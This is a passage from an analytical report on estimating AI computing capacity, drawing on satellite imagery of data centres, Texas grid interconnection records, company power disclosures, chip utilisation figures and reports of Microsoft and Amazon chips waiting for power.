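*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies these methods to one of China's largest AI data centres, a campus in Inner Mongolia with three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye, who work with Epoch AI, excluded the northern zone because its roofs have few or no cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to have more than ten times the industry's average power density, so buildings with so little cooling are unlikely to hold many of them.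 This left four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling, two in the south and two in the west.

To decide which of the four were running, the authors looked for activity on the roofs. One image shows what appears to be condensed water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts" around them because the satellite's camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in several places.

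Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of operations at three buildings to June 2025, May 2026 and August 2026. In March 2026, the second of these had its cooling towers, but no vapour was visible above them and a crane still stood over the building. By May its fans were moving and cars were parked in front, so Epoch AI counted it as operational. The fourth building has not yet shown signs of operation. It received its completion filing around 23 September, and Epoch AI allows three more months for fitting the servers.

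The estimate of computing power then takes several steps, and only some of them rely on images:

| Step | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| IT power that the cooling can support in four buildings | 286 MW | Cooling units visible in images |
| Reduced to 76% for empty racks | 216 MW | Reported rack occupancy for the whole Horinger district |
| Three buildings in operation | 170 MW | Moving fans, vapour, finished exteriors |
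| Chips in those buildings | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B | Estimates of Huawei's sales, with a four-month lag |
| Computing power | 81,000 H100e | Huawei's figures for chip performance |

The occupancy rate is the least certain input to the estimate of installed compute. Without it, the estimate for the same three buildings would be about 107,000 H100e. The rate is an average for the district, and Huawei's AI buildings could be fuller or emptier than that.

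Moving fans show that the cooling is on, which could mean a full hall, a few racks or a test before the servers arrive. Epoch AI counts each building at its full estimated capacity from the day it judges the building operational, so a gradual start looks like a sudden jump in the data.

Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, with the upper end almost four times the lower. As a check, they compared the result with Huawei's sales. The campus would have used 11% of all 910C chips sold by the end of March 2026, a plausible share for one of the company's largest sites. This comparison shows that Huawei had enough chips to fill the buildings, but not that it sent them there.

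Thermal images could provide more direct evidence of activity. In December 2025, the British satellite company SatVu released an image, with pixels 3.5 metres across, of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Rockdale, Texas. It shows heat from the cooling systems and substations (SatVu, 2025). A warm roof would indicate more reliably than a moving fan that the machines inside are drawing power, but estimating the number of chips from the heat would still require assumptions about the equipment.

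### Checking company claims against images

Satellite images are most conclusive when they show that a building lacks equipment it would need. Too little cooling rules out running at full power, whereas a building with plenty of cooling may still be empty.

Elon Musk described xAI's Colossus 2 as a gigawatt cluster in January 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that the site had only 350 megawatts of cooling at the time, according to Epoch AI's satellite analysis. The product specifications allow for the cooling model to be too low by at most a factor of two, so the site could have cooled no more than 700 megawatts.

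SpaceX's stock-market filing supports the lower figure. It lists the first cluster at 210 megawatts, a second at 220 and an expansion of more than 400. Epoch AI matches the first cluster to equipment in place by October 2025, and the second to a cooling array that was nearly complete but not yet in use in January 2026 and was finished by April. The three stages total about 830 megawatts of server power, which Epoch AI believes the site reached in June.

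The filing also provides a good test of the cooling method, because SemiAnalysis had published an estimate beforehand. *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* counted 119 chillers on the site on 22 August 2025 and put their capacity at roughly 200 megawatts, enough for about 110,000 GB200 chips. SpaceX's figures for the first cluster were almost the same.

Satellite images contradicted a company's claim about construction in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, a data-centre company, announced in October 2024 that its 100-megawatt site in Ajman would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found unfinished foundations in an image taken 18 days earlier, and found that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also postponed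 completion of the first phase to December 2026.

### How long construction takes

Construction times vary widely, even between buildings on the same campus. The table uses Epoch AI's dates for the start of land clearing and for first operation. Many of these dates depend on when a satellite took a clear picture, so they can be off by weeks or more.

| Building | Land clearing | First operation | Months |
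|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, first cluster | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 |
| Stargate Abilene, Building 1 | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 |
| Horinger, Building 1 | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 |
| Horinger, Building 4 | October 2023 | May 2026 | 31 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, Building 1 | July 2023 | April 2026 | 33 |

Colossus 2 was built quickly partly because Musk's company bought an existing warehouse for the first cluster instead of putting up a new building.

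The measured construction time of a data center can vary by months depending on the start and end points chosen. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* gives 12 months for the first two buildings at Abilene, the fastest time the energy-data firm had measured. It counts from September 2024, when the buildings began to rise, to Crusoe's announcement a year later that they were operational. Epoch AI counts from the clearing of the land in May 2024. It puts the start of operations at Building 2 in December 2025, because trucks and construction equipment were still around the building in late September. That gives a construction time of almost 19 months for Building 2.

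Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete. Workers need this time to finish the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, the analysts don't count the building as running until they see it.

Epoch AI's forecasts have tended to be a little early. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast that Fairwater's first phase would start in March 2026, but it started in mid-April. It also forecast that total facility power would pass one gigawatt at Colossus 2 in February and at Abilene in July. Assuming a peak PUE of 1.4, Epoch AI's later estimates imply that Colossus 2 passed that level between April and June, and that Abilene would not do so before November.

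Later phases are harder to predict because the plans can change. The same forecast had Fairwater fully operational by September 2027. Microsoft has since redesigned part of the campus, and Epoch AI now expects the last buildings in May 2028.

### What the database covers

Epoch AI reports that the database now includes 96 data centres with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. It estimates that these sites accounted for 46% of the world's deployed AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%.

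This percentage measures how much of the world's compute Epoch AI has surveyed. Many of the other 54% of chips are probably running in data centres that the database leaves out, including most that opened before 2024 and the many below 100 megawatts. In November 2025 the database covered only 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15% of the world's compute. The rise to 46% in 13 months came partly from new buildings and partly from analysts adding existing sites.

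The database therefore cannot yet show how many of the world's purchased chips are installed. Dividing its total by 46% would only reproduce Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales, because Epoch AI derived that percentage from them. A useful comparison would need a company whose sites Epoch AI had surveyed almost completely and whose purchases it had estimated without using data from those sites.

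## What power records show about energised capacity and its use

A satellite image can show that a data centre has the equipment to run, but rarely how much electricity it uses. Utilities and grid operators measure this. Their records distinguish between the power a developer has requested, the power it is allowed to draw, and the power it actually draws. Operators tend to publish totals, partly to protect their customers' data, so an outsider can seldom look up a single site.

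### From a request to live power

Much of the public evidence comes from Texas. The state's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), reports regularly on "large loads", customers such as data centres, bitcoin mines and factories that want 75 megawatts or more. ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) covers the process from the first request to normal operation.

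A developer first requests a certain number of megawatts by a certain date. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* points out that a project can have land, an announced size and a request but no financing, customer or way to bring in the power.

Engineers then study whether the existing lines can carry the load and which upgrades it would need. They also check how the site would respond to a brief voltage drop. A data centre may disconnect from the grid to protect its servers, and if several large ones do so together, the grid suddenly has too much supply. In June 2026 ERCOT reported that four groups of large loads could cause a loss of more than 3.2 gigawatts of demand in this way.

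The developer next signs a contract with the local utility. AEP Texas, one of the state's utilities, asks for proof of funding and site control, and for construction money upfront. It also asks developers to disclose overlapping requests, because applying in several places for one project makes demand look larger than it is.

The utility then builds a substation and any new lines, which can be a large project. Oncor, another Texas utility, proposed $1.2 billion of work to connect large loads south of Dallas and Fort Worth. ERCOT combined this with a neighbouring project and recommended a $2.9 billion version, which its board endorsed in April 2026, according to ERCOT's *System Planning Monthly Status Update* (2026). The combined project still needs engineering, routing, licensing and construction. At the end of May, ERCOT was reviewing another $29 billion of proposed transmission work, some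 of it for large loads.

When the equipment is ready, ERCOT gives approval to energise and the site can start drawing power. The site may not get its full load on the first day, or have the servers to use it. At Abilene, for example, the buildings came into use in stages over many months.

### Why the connection can take longer than the building

The AI data centres in the previous section took 8 to 33 months from land clearing to first operation. A grid connection can take longer because connection studies are backlogged, and the utility often cannot start work on new lines until the studies are complete.

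ERCOT used to study requests one at a time. *Large Load Development*, by Texas RE, which monitors the reliability of the Texas grid, explains that there were too many requests for this to work for planners or developers. In June 2026 the state's utility regulator approved a new process in which ERCOT studies many projects together, starting with a group called Batch Zero. According to lli-radar's *PGRR145 / NPRR1325 · the batch study process*, ERCOT will allocate megawatts to each project, and the developer will make the allocation firm by signing an agreement and committing money.

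ERCOT originally planned to allocate power in April 2027, but the schedule has already slipped. In August 2026 the governor, Greg Abbott, ordered officials to verify data-centre projects before letting them advance, and ERCOT missed its first deadline for sorting the requests. Officials aimed to file a report on the audit by 10 December, and Utility Dive reported that ERCOT did not yet know how the interruption would affect the study. ERCOT expects a final transmission plan for Batch Zero in autumn 2027. Projects left out of Batch Zero must wait for the next batch, which should start around June 2027.

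Suppose a developer in Batch Zero cleared its land in June 2026 and its first building took 16 months, as the first one at Abilene did. The building would be ready in October 2027, at about the time ERCOT published its plan for the new lines. If the site depended on one of those lines, the building would lack full power until the utility finished the line. A site that needed no major upgrades could connect much sooner.

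Many developers seem to have planned for a faster process. When ERCOT had just over 200 gigawatts under study, Henry wrote in *Large Load Update* that most projects aimed to start by the second quarter of 2028. That would be less than a year after the Batch Zero plan.

The problem extends beyond Texas. Texas RE's *Large Computational Loads* (2026) notes that in June federal regulators ordered six other regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for data centres and other large users.

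### Generating power on site

A developer can avoid some of this wait by installing gas turbines on site to power the data centre directly. The developer still needs a gas supply and an air-quality permit, but the servers can start before the utility has finished its power lines. xAI used temporary turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis.

Many more developers plan to generate their own power. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) tracks projects of more than 100 megawatts. About a third of those proposed in 2025 would use some on-site power, either alongside the grid or instead of it. The seven largest AI campuses in its data propose a total of 45 gigawatts of off-grid power, mostly from natural gas. Developers may cancel or shrink many of these projects. In Texas, ERCOT's *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (2026) found that new generation planned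 alongside large loads had risen markedly since late 2025.

On-site power makes energised compute harder to count. A grid operator's consumption records would omit a fully off-grid data centre. If a site uses both grid and on-site power, the grid meter records only part of its consumption. Counting turbines can overstate energised compute, because an off-grid site needs spare turbines for maintenance and breakdowns.

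### Whether the United States is short of electricity

*What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but cannot get it to them. Before a data centre or power plant can connect, the grid operator has to study its effect on the rest of the grid, and these studies have a long backlog. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Gillett blames two rules in particular. Operators take requests in the order they arrive, so a valuable project can be stuck behind a less important one. They also give no credit to customers who offer to cover their own power needs for short periods, although this could reduce the strain on the grid when demand is highest.

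The Texas records support part of this argument. ERCOT's *Assessing The Grid* (2026) lists about 464 gigawatts of power plants and batteries waiting to connect at the end of June, almost as much as the 474 gigawatts of large loads waiting to use power. But batteries, which store electricity and don't generate it, make up 37% of the supply queue.

The argument is weaker if developers build a large part of what they have requested. The 474 gigawatts of requests in Texas are more than five times the grid's record demand, so even a quarter of them would exceed that record. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports that Texas added about 23 gigawatts of generation between 2024 and 2025. That is close to the amount of new load that had passed its studies by April 2026. Gillett's explanation is plausible for projects that are nearly ready, but Texas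 would need both more lines and far more power plants to serve the whole queue.

### Requested, approved and observed power in Texas

ERCOT sorts large loads into five stages. Data Center Frontier gives the figures from the April 2026 report, which covers projects planned through 2033:

| Stage | Gigawatts | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321.0 | 72.0% |
| Studies under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21.0% |
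| Studies approved | 22.0 | 4.9% |
| Approved to energise, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Observed in operation | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| Total | 445.8 | 100% |

The first row is close to what this reference calls announced capacity, and the last is the closest to energised capacity. Most of the projects are recent and not due to start for years, so the 1.3% is not a success rate. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record* shows that the total grew from 38 gigawatts in September 2022 to 439 in May 2026, including a rise of 172 gigawatts in March 2026 alone.

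The 3.2 gigawatts in the fourth row belong to sites that have permission to draw power but are not yet using it. They may be waiting for servers, cooling or customers, but not for electricity. A finished building that is waiting for a power line would be counted in one of the earlier rows, where ERCOT's totals do not distinguish finished buildings from sites where nothing has been built.

Even the power in use has several possible values. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), from March, explains that "observed energized" adds up the highest consumption ever recorded at each site. A second figure adds up each site's highest consumption in a single month, and came to 3,883 megawatts. A third takes the highest combined consumption at any one moment of the month, which was 3,801 megawatts. Against the 9,042 megawatts that ERCOT had approved to energise by then, the monthly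 figure is 43%. (The slides date these readings to March 2025, but lli-radar places them in March 2026, which fits the date of the report.)

The all-time measure is about 2 gigawatts higher than the monthly one, though they come from reports a month apart. Some sites must therefore have used much more power in the past than they did in March. The March report is dated the 13th, so its monthly peaks can cover only the first part of the month. The all-time peak is a better estimate of what sites can run, since equipment that has run once can usually run again, while the monthly peak is a better estimate of what they were running at the time.

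None of these figures measures AI capacity specifically. Data centres account for about 90% of the requests, but the large loads also include bitcoin mines and factories, which may make up a larger share of the loads already in operation than of the requests. Dividing 5.9 gigawatts by the power needed per AI chip would therefore probably overestimate the number of chips.

Contracts are firmer evidence than requests, but a contract can also be signed years before the power is used. AEP Texas alone reported 41 gigawatts of contracted new load through 2030, about seven times the large-load consumption ERCOT had observed across its whole grid.

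### CoreWeave's contracted and active power

The table makes a similar comparison for a single business, CoreWeave. It combines the company's earlier figures with those from Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Expands AI Cloud Infrastructure to 2.9 GW, Triples Revenue* and Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026).

| End of | Contracted power | Active power | Active share |
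|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 2.9 GW | 0.59 GW | 20% |
| December 2025 | 3.1 GW | 0.85 GW | 27% |
| June 2026 | 3.7 GW | 1.5 GW | 41% |
| September 2026 | 4.6 GW | 1.7 GW | 37% |

CoreWeave's active power almost tripled in a year, but by the end of that year it was only 59% of the power the company had under contract at the start. At least 41% of that contracted power was therefore still not active twelve months later.

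The active share fell in the third quarter of 2026 because CoreWeave added more than 900 megawatts of contracts but only about 200 megawatts of active power. It had added nearly 500 megawatts of active power in the previous quarter, The Energy Mag reported. Active power is likely to grow unevenly when capacity arrives one building at a time, so one slow quarter is weak evidence of a lasting problem.

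CoreWeave's spending outpaced its power supply. It brought some equipment deliveries forward, and its capital expenditure for the quarter reached $14.5 billion, above the $13.5 billion top of its forecast. Its forecast for active power at the end of the year stayed at just over 1.85 gigawatts. At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt for a complete data centre, $14.5 billion would pay for about 380 megawatts, nearly twice what became active, so converting the spending directly into running chips would give too high a count. Some of the money was presumably for buildings and chips due to start in later quarters.

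### From OpenAI's gigawatts to chips

OpenAI has disclosed computing capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. These figures describe capacity the company was using, so they are closer to energised compute than to purchases. They do not include a list of sites or chips.

Epoch AI first estimates how much IT power each figure represents:

IT power = (disclosed power + rounding error) × definition factor × accuracy factor

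Rounding could put each disclosure off by up to 50 megawatts, which is a quarter of the 2023 figure but less than 3% of the 2025 one. The definition factor allows for the possibility that OpenAI meant power for the whole facility. The accuracy factor, from 0.9 to 1.2, covers other errors in the company's total. The resulting estimate for the end of 2025 is 1,950 megawatts, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291.

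Epoch AI then divides the power among chip models by assuming that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matches the mix Nvidia sold over roughly the same period, after a delay for installation. It weights the sales by each chip's power use, so if Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip, 60% of OpenAI's new power would go to the first and 40% to the second.

The amount of computing a megawatt supports depends on the mix of chips, because newer chips do more with the same power. An H100 needs about 1,453 watts, including its share of the power for other equipment, so a megawatt supports 688 H100 equivalents (H100e). A GB200 needs 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt supports about 1,210 H100e. If OpenAI's 1,950 megawatts powered only H100s, OpenAI would have 1.34 million H100e, compared with 2.36 million if they powered only GB200s.

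Epoch AI's central estimate of OpenAI's computing capacity is 384,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million for the later figure. Estimated capacity therefore grew by a factor of 4.5 during 2025, while OpenAI's power grew by a factor of 3.2.

Epoch AI checked these results against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Converting that spending at market rental prices gives 506,000 H100e for the end of 2024, 32% above the estimate from power, and 1.64 million for the end of 2025, 6% below the corresponding estimate. The close agreement in 2025 is reassuring because prices and power are largely separate kinds of evidence, but the larger gap in 2024 suggests that the agreement was partly luck.

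The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. The only power figure for the end of 2025 is OpenAI's estimate, in a memo to its investors, that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Google's and Amazon's chips. OpenAI may also have misjudged its competitor's capacity.

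### Why a data centre draws less than its capacity

Uptime Institute expects giant data centres to use 50 to 80% of their power capacity on average. It says the figure depends on the overhead for cooling and other systems, the share of floor space that holds running equipment, and how heavily that equipment is used.

A facility with a capacity of 100 megawatts and a peak PUE of 1.4 can support 71 megawatts of IT power. If 90% of the equipment is in place and running, and it draws 80% of its maximum on average, the computers use 51 megawatts. With an average PUE of 1.3 over the year, the meter would show an average of 67 megawatts.

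An analyst who mistook those 67 megawatts for the site's capacity would divide by 1.4 and get 48 megawatts of IT power, which is a third too low. The highest reading of the year would give a better estimate, though it would still leave out empty racks. Conversely, calculating the site's electricity consumption from its capacity would give a figure 50% too high in this example.

### From powered chips to useful work

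A chip with power and cooling may still sit idle. Demand for answers from AI models varies during the day, and a company that wants quick responses has to keep enough chips ready for the busiest hours. A shortage of customers is a less likely cause of idle chips at the moment. CoreWeave's managers said that its prices rose by about 25% in July 2026 and another 10% later in the quarter, and that even older chips had become 30 to 50% more expensive to rent. CoreWeave has an interest in reporting strong demand, but its revenue also beat its forecast.

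In training, thousands of chips work on one model in step, so a single failure can stop all of them. The operators then restart from the last saved copy of the model and repeat the lost work. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to the company's 2024 account. Because restarts were quick, the run still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

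Even without interruptions, chips do not reach their theoretical speed, because they spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Developers measure how close chips come to that speed by dividing the number of operations the model needs by the number the chips could have performed at their peak in the same time. Meta reported 38 to 43% for Llama 3.

That percentage refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the format Meta used for most of the training. An H100 can perform twice as many operations per second in 8-bit format, and H100e is based on that 8-bit rate. The same run achieved only about 20% of the 8-bit peak. Utilisation figures are therefore comparable only if they refer to the same number format.

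In October, *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* (Cawley, 2026) reported Nvidia's claim that as little as 60% of the electricity a data centre consumes goes to actual AI work, and that failures and restarts use up 10%. The wording "as little as" suggests that 60% is a poor case, not an average. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the claim, since it sells chips, networks and software to customers who want to waste less power.

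The numbers are plausible for a site with high overheads. If a facility has a PUE of 1.4, about 71% of its electricity reaches the computing equipment. Losing another 10% of the total to failures would leave 61%. At a PUE of 1.1, the same losses would leave 81%, so the figure may depend as much on cooling as on the chips. The figure cannot be compared directly with Meta's 38 to 43%, because a chip waiting for data in the middle of a job still uses power, and Nvidia could reasonably count that power as AI work.

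### A test of two shortcut factors

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose a simple estimate of the useful computing power of a country's chips. They multiply the chips' theoretical output by an "operational" factor of 80% for training or 40% for inference (running finished models for users), then by a "delivered" factor of 10%, because memory cannot supply data as fast as the chips can process it. They say the true delivered share may be anywhere from 1% to 30%.

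The delivered factor of 10% is far below Meta's 38 to 43% because it is applied to a higher peak speed. Clancy and Naugle rate each H100 at 4 petaFLOPS, or 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is the advertised 8-bit speed with sparsity. That is twice the figure Epoch AI uses and four times the 16-bit peak against which Meta measured its run.

| Per H100 in training | Clancy and Naugle | Meta's Llama 3 run |
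|---|---|---|
| Theoretical peak | 4 petaFLOPS | 0.99 petaFLOPS |
| Share of peak achieved while running | 10% | 38–43% |
| Share of time spent running | 80% | just over 90% |
| Useful output | 0.32 petaFLOPS | about 0.34–0.39 petaFLOPS |

The two results are close because the peak is four times too high for this kind of training and the delivered factor is about four times too low, so the errors cancel out. Clancy and Naugle's own check is consistent with this. They used their factors to calculate how long recent models should have taken to train, and the results ranged from 0.69 to 1.76 times the reported durations, with a median of 0.96.

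The factors work only when applied together to the 4-petaFLOPS figure. Applying them to Epoch AI's figure of 1.979 petaFLOPS per H100 would give 0.16 petaFLOPS, less than half of what Meta achieved. Using the 4-petaFLOPS figure without the factors overstates capacity. For Colossus 2, Clancy and Naugle convert an earlier Epoch AI estimate of about 281,000 H100e into 1.12 × 10²¹ operations per second, twice what Epoch AI's definition of an H100e would give.

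The 40% factor for inference has much less support. The check against reported durations covers only training runs, and neither Meta's measurements nor Nvidia's claim shows how busy chips are when they serve users. The paper's worked example for inference also contains a slip. It starts with 1 petaFLOPS, applies the 40% factor to get 0.4, and then gives 0.4 again as the delivered figure, when applying the 10% factor should give 0.04.

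## Reports of chips waiting for power at Microsoft and Amazon

Grid records can show that a site has less power than its owner wants, but not whether the owner has chips waiting for it. The best public evidence on that is a remark by Microsoft's chief executive in late 2025 and internal Amazon emails leaked in October 2026.

### Microsoft's lack of warm shells

Satya Nadella made the remark on the podcast BG2 Pod. According to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, the host asked whether he agreed with Nvidia's Jensen Huang that there was no chance of a surplus of computing power in the next two to three years. Nadella answered that nobody could really predict such cycles, and that his biggest problem was power and finishing buildings quickly enough near a supply of it.

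Redmondmag's *Microsoft Is Sitting on a Pile of Unused GPUs* quotes the rest of the answer. Nadella said that a company that failed to build fast enough might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and added, "In fact, that is my problem today." He said Microsoft could get enough chips, but "I don't have warm shells to plug into".

Warm shells need cooling as well as power, so a grid connection alone might not have been enough to get these chips running. The chips counted towards Microsoft's nominal compute but not its installed compute.

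Nadella did not say how many chips were in storage or, as Redmondmag noted, how many data centres were affected. Redmondmag's columnist guessed that these were the sites in Wisconsin and Ohio where Microsoft had paused construction. The guess is plausible for Wisconsin, where the first Fairwater building had its cooling equipment in place that September but did not start operating until April 2026. But Redmondmag offered no evidence that the stored chips were meant for that building.

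Nadella's "a bunch of chips" could be a normal amount for a company of Microsoft's size. Microsoft added about $39 billion of computing equipment in the second half of 2025, or $1.5 billion a week. If each delivery waited two weeks for installation, Microsoft would have had about $3 billion of equipment in storage at any time. Nadella's phrase could describe that amount or one several times larger.

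### Amazon's Early Rack Receipt

TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* summarises a Business Insider report based on internal emails from August 2026 and a recording of a September staff meeting at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. AWS used to take ownership of a rack only when the finished product reached a data centre. Under a process called Early Rack Receipt, it now takes ownership earlier in the supply chain. AWS expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia GB300 racks this way in August and about $3 billion a month afterwards.

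Sunil (2026), in *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses*, adds that, according to one email, the monthly deliveries were projected to continue "for the foreseeable future". According to another, at least one team lacked "a clear forecasted path" for getting the racks into data centres. Sunil cites people familiar with the matter as saying that some sites had floor space for more racks but not enough power to turn them on, so the racks had to go to intermediate warehouses. The dollar figures come from the emails.

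AWS could have put the racks in those halls anyway, and they would have counted as installed but not energised. Racks in a warehouse count only as purchased. A power shortage can therefore reduce the installed count too, and an inspector who compared the racks in a hall with its power supply might find no mismatch.

An Amazon spokesperson called storing finished racks in a warehouse "best business practice". The company also denied lacking an overall plan for installing them, according to *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* (SecurityDog, 2026), a short German article. The denial is consistent with the emails, since one team may have had no forecast in August even if the company as a whole had a plan.

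*媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives a fuller version of Amazon's reply, in which the company said it normally keeps hardware near a site until the power is ready. This confirms that hardware waits for power, but not for how long. A labour shortage may also contribute to the wait. At the staff meeting, AWS's infrastructure chief, Prasad Kalyanaraman, said plumbers and electricians were so scarce in West Texas that Amazon was paying for housing to bring them in.

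All of these articles rely on Business Insider, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The $5 billion and $3 billion figures are forecasts from emails, and actual deliveries may have differed.

### From monthly deliveries to an idle stock

At Epoch AI's price of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking, $3 billion buys equipment for about 115 megawatts of IT power. At the 2.11 kilowatts per chip used earlier, that is about 55,000 B300 chips, or 138,000 H100e. The $5 billion for August corresponds to about 190 megawatts. At SemiAnalysis's price for the older GB200 rack, the monthly figure would be slightly higher, 130 to 142 megawatts, but a GB300 rack probably costs more.

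The 115 megawatts is a rate of delivery. The number of racks in storage also depends on how long each one stays there:

Stored racks = racks received per month × average wait in months

The table applies this to $3 billion a month, assuming that deliveries and waiting times stay constant.

| Average wait | Value in storage | IT power needed | B300 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | $1.5 billion | 58 MW | 27,000 |
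| One month | $3 billion | 115 MW | 55,000 |
| Three months | $9 billion | 346 MW | 164,000 |
| Six months | $18 billion | 692 MW | 328,000 |

The reports do not give the average wait, but the process is new, which limits how many racks could be waiting. If Early Rack Receipt began in August and deliveries matched the forecast, AWS had received $11 billion of racks this way by the end of October. Even if it had installed none of them, they would have needed about 420 megawatts. According to Cleanview figures cited by 龙, Amazon's data centres already have 13.9 gigawatts in operation, so the waiting racks would equal 3% of that. They would be a larger share of Amazon's AI capacity, because the 13.9 gigawatts include ordinary cloud computing.

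Some of this stock may not reflect a new delay. Under the old arrangement, a finished rack with no data centre ready for it could have waited at the supplier's premises, and Amazon would not have owned it. If Amazon now stores the same rack for the same time, its stock of idle chips grows even though no chip starts running later. Epoch AI's count of chips sold might also stay the same, since Nvidia often books the sale even earlier.

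龙 also points out that the expected deliveries for August and September add up to $8 billion, the same value as the Nvidia chips that Amazon was trying to sell to investors and lease back, according to the Financial Times. The match looks like a coincidence, because the newspaper's sources said those chips were already deployed in more than a dozen data centres and so cannot be the ones in the warehouses.

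### Whether idle chips are a sign of weak demand

Redmondmag asked why Microsoft should order more chips if it already had some it wasn't using. One possibility is that the industry has bought more chips than customers want to use. In that case, the rental price of chips already running should be falling as their owners compete for customers.

Renting AI chips has become more expensive. 龙 cites an index of on-demand rental prices for Nvidia's B200 outside the largest cloud companies. The index stood at $6.01 per GPU-hour in October 2026, up 40% from a low of $4.29 in January and close to the record of $6.11 set in March. Rich Privorotsky, a Goldman Sachs trader, wrote that even the old A100 still rented for a good price and that the scarcity of usable computing power was undeniable.

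In July, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company could not meet all of its 2026 demand and that this would probably continue into 2027, RBN Energy reported. By October, he was saying that capacity had sold out for 2026, most of 2027 and a large part of 2028, according to 凤凰网's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on a podcast interview.

Jassy has an obvious reason to say this, since Amazon plans to invest $220 billion this year and investors worry that the amount is too high. Kalyanaraman's account is more persuasive because it includes a missed target. He disclosed that Jassy was promised in 2023 that AWS would end its capacity shortage before 2027. Amazon now expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 as well.

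The evidence from inside AWS is weaker. Newsquawk relayed a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that AWS had told its own engineers to use less processor and AI chip capacity to leave more for customers. Newsquawk treated the report as unconfirmed. At Microsoft, Nadella said he sometimes had to turn down demand, including some from OpenAI, because a huge data centre for one customer in one place did not suit Microsoft's long-term plans.

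High rents are good evidence that running chips are scarce now, but not that they will stay scarce. Rents are high partly because the stored chips are not yet running. If many of them started within a few months of each other, rents could fall even if demand kept growing. The index also leaves out the largest cloud companies, which own most of the world's AI chips and often rent them out under long contracts.

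### Why a company buys chips before it has power

龙 reports that Kalyanaraman believes Amazon does better when it spends capital as late as possible. Early Rack Receipt does the opposite because, according to SecurityDog, the scarce hardware might go to someone else if Amazon waited. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* (2026) describes a trade-off between securing supply and leaving expensive equipment waiting.

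A rough calculation shows how this trade-off can favour buying early. At Epoch AI's prices, a B300 costs about $55,000 with its share of servers and networking. If it has a useful life of five years, each month in storage wastes about $900 of its value. At the October price for a B200, a chip rented around the clock would bring in about $4,400 a month. If the power is ready and the chip arrives a month late, the company loses that rent but saves the $900 of ageing, so it is $3,500 worse off, about four times the loss from buying a month too early. Buying early therefore pays off on average if the chance that the power will be ready is more than about one in five.

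Amazon probably earns less per chip, because much of its capacity goes to customers with long contracts. Jassy said that most server agreements run for five years and usually break even after three. To break even in three years, a $55,000 chip would have to earn about $1,500 a month after running costs. At that rate, a month's delay would cost Amazon only about $600, and buying early would make sense only if the chance of having power was above 60%.

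Scarcity strengthens the case for buying early. If a company that passes up a delivery has to wait three months for the next one, an empty place in a powered hall costs it $1,800 instead of $600. Buying early is then worthwhile if the chance of having power is above one in three. The calculation leaves out interest and storage costs, which make buying early less attractive, and the cost of the empty hall itself, which makes it more attractive.

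Grid connection rules can give companies another reason to keep racks on hand, because a late project may lose some of its power. AWS has an internal dashboard called "Secured Power at Risk", which tracks, among other things, clauses under which it could lose a share of grid capacity if a project misses its milestones.

A company whose own data hall is late will also struggle to rent a ready one elsewhere. Data Center World cites the property firm JLL, which put the vacancy rate in North American data centres at 1% for the third year in a row.

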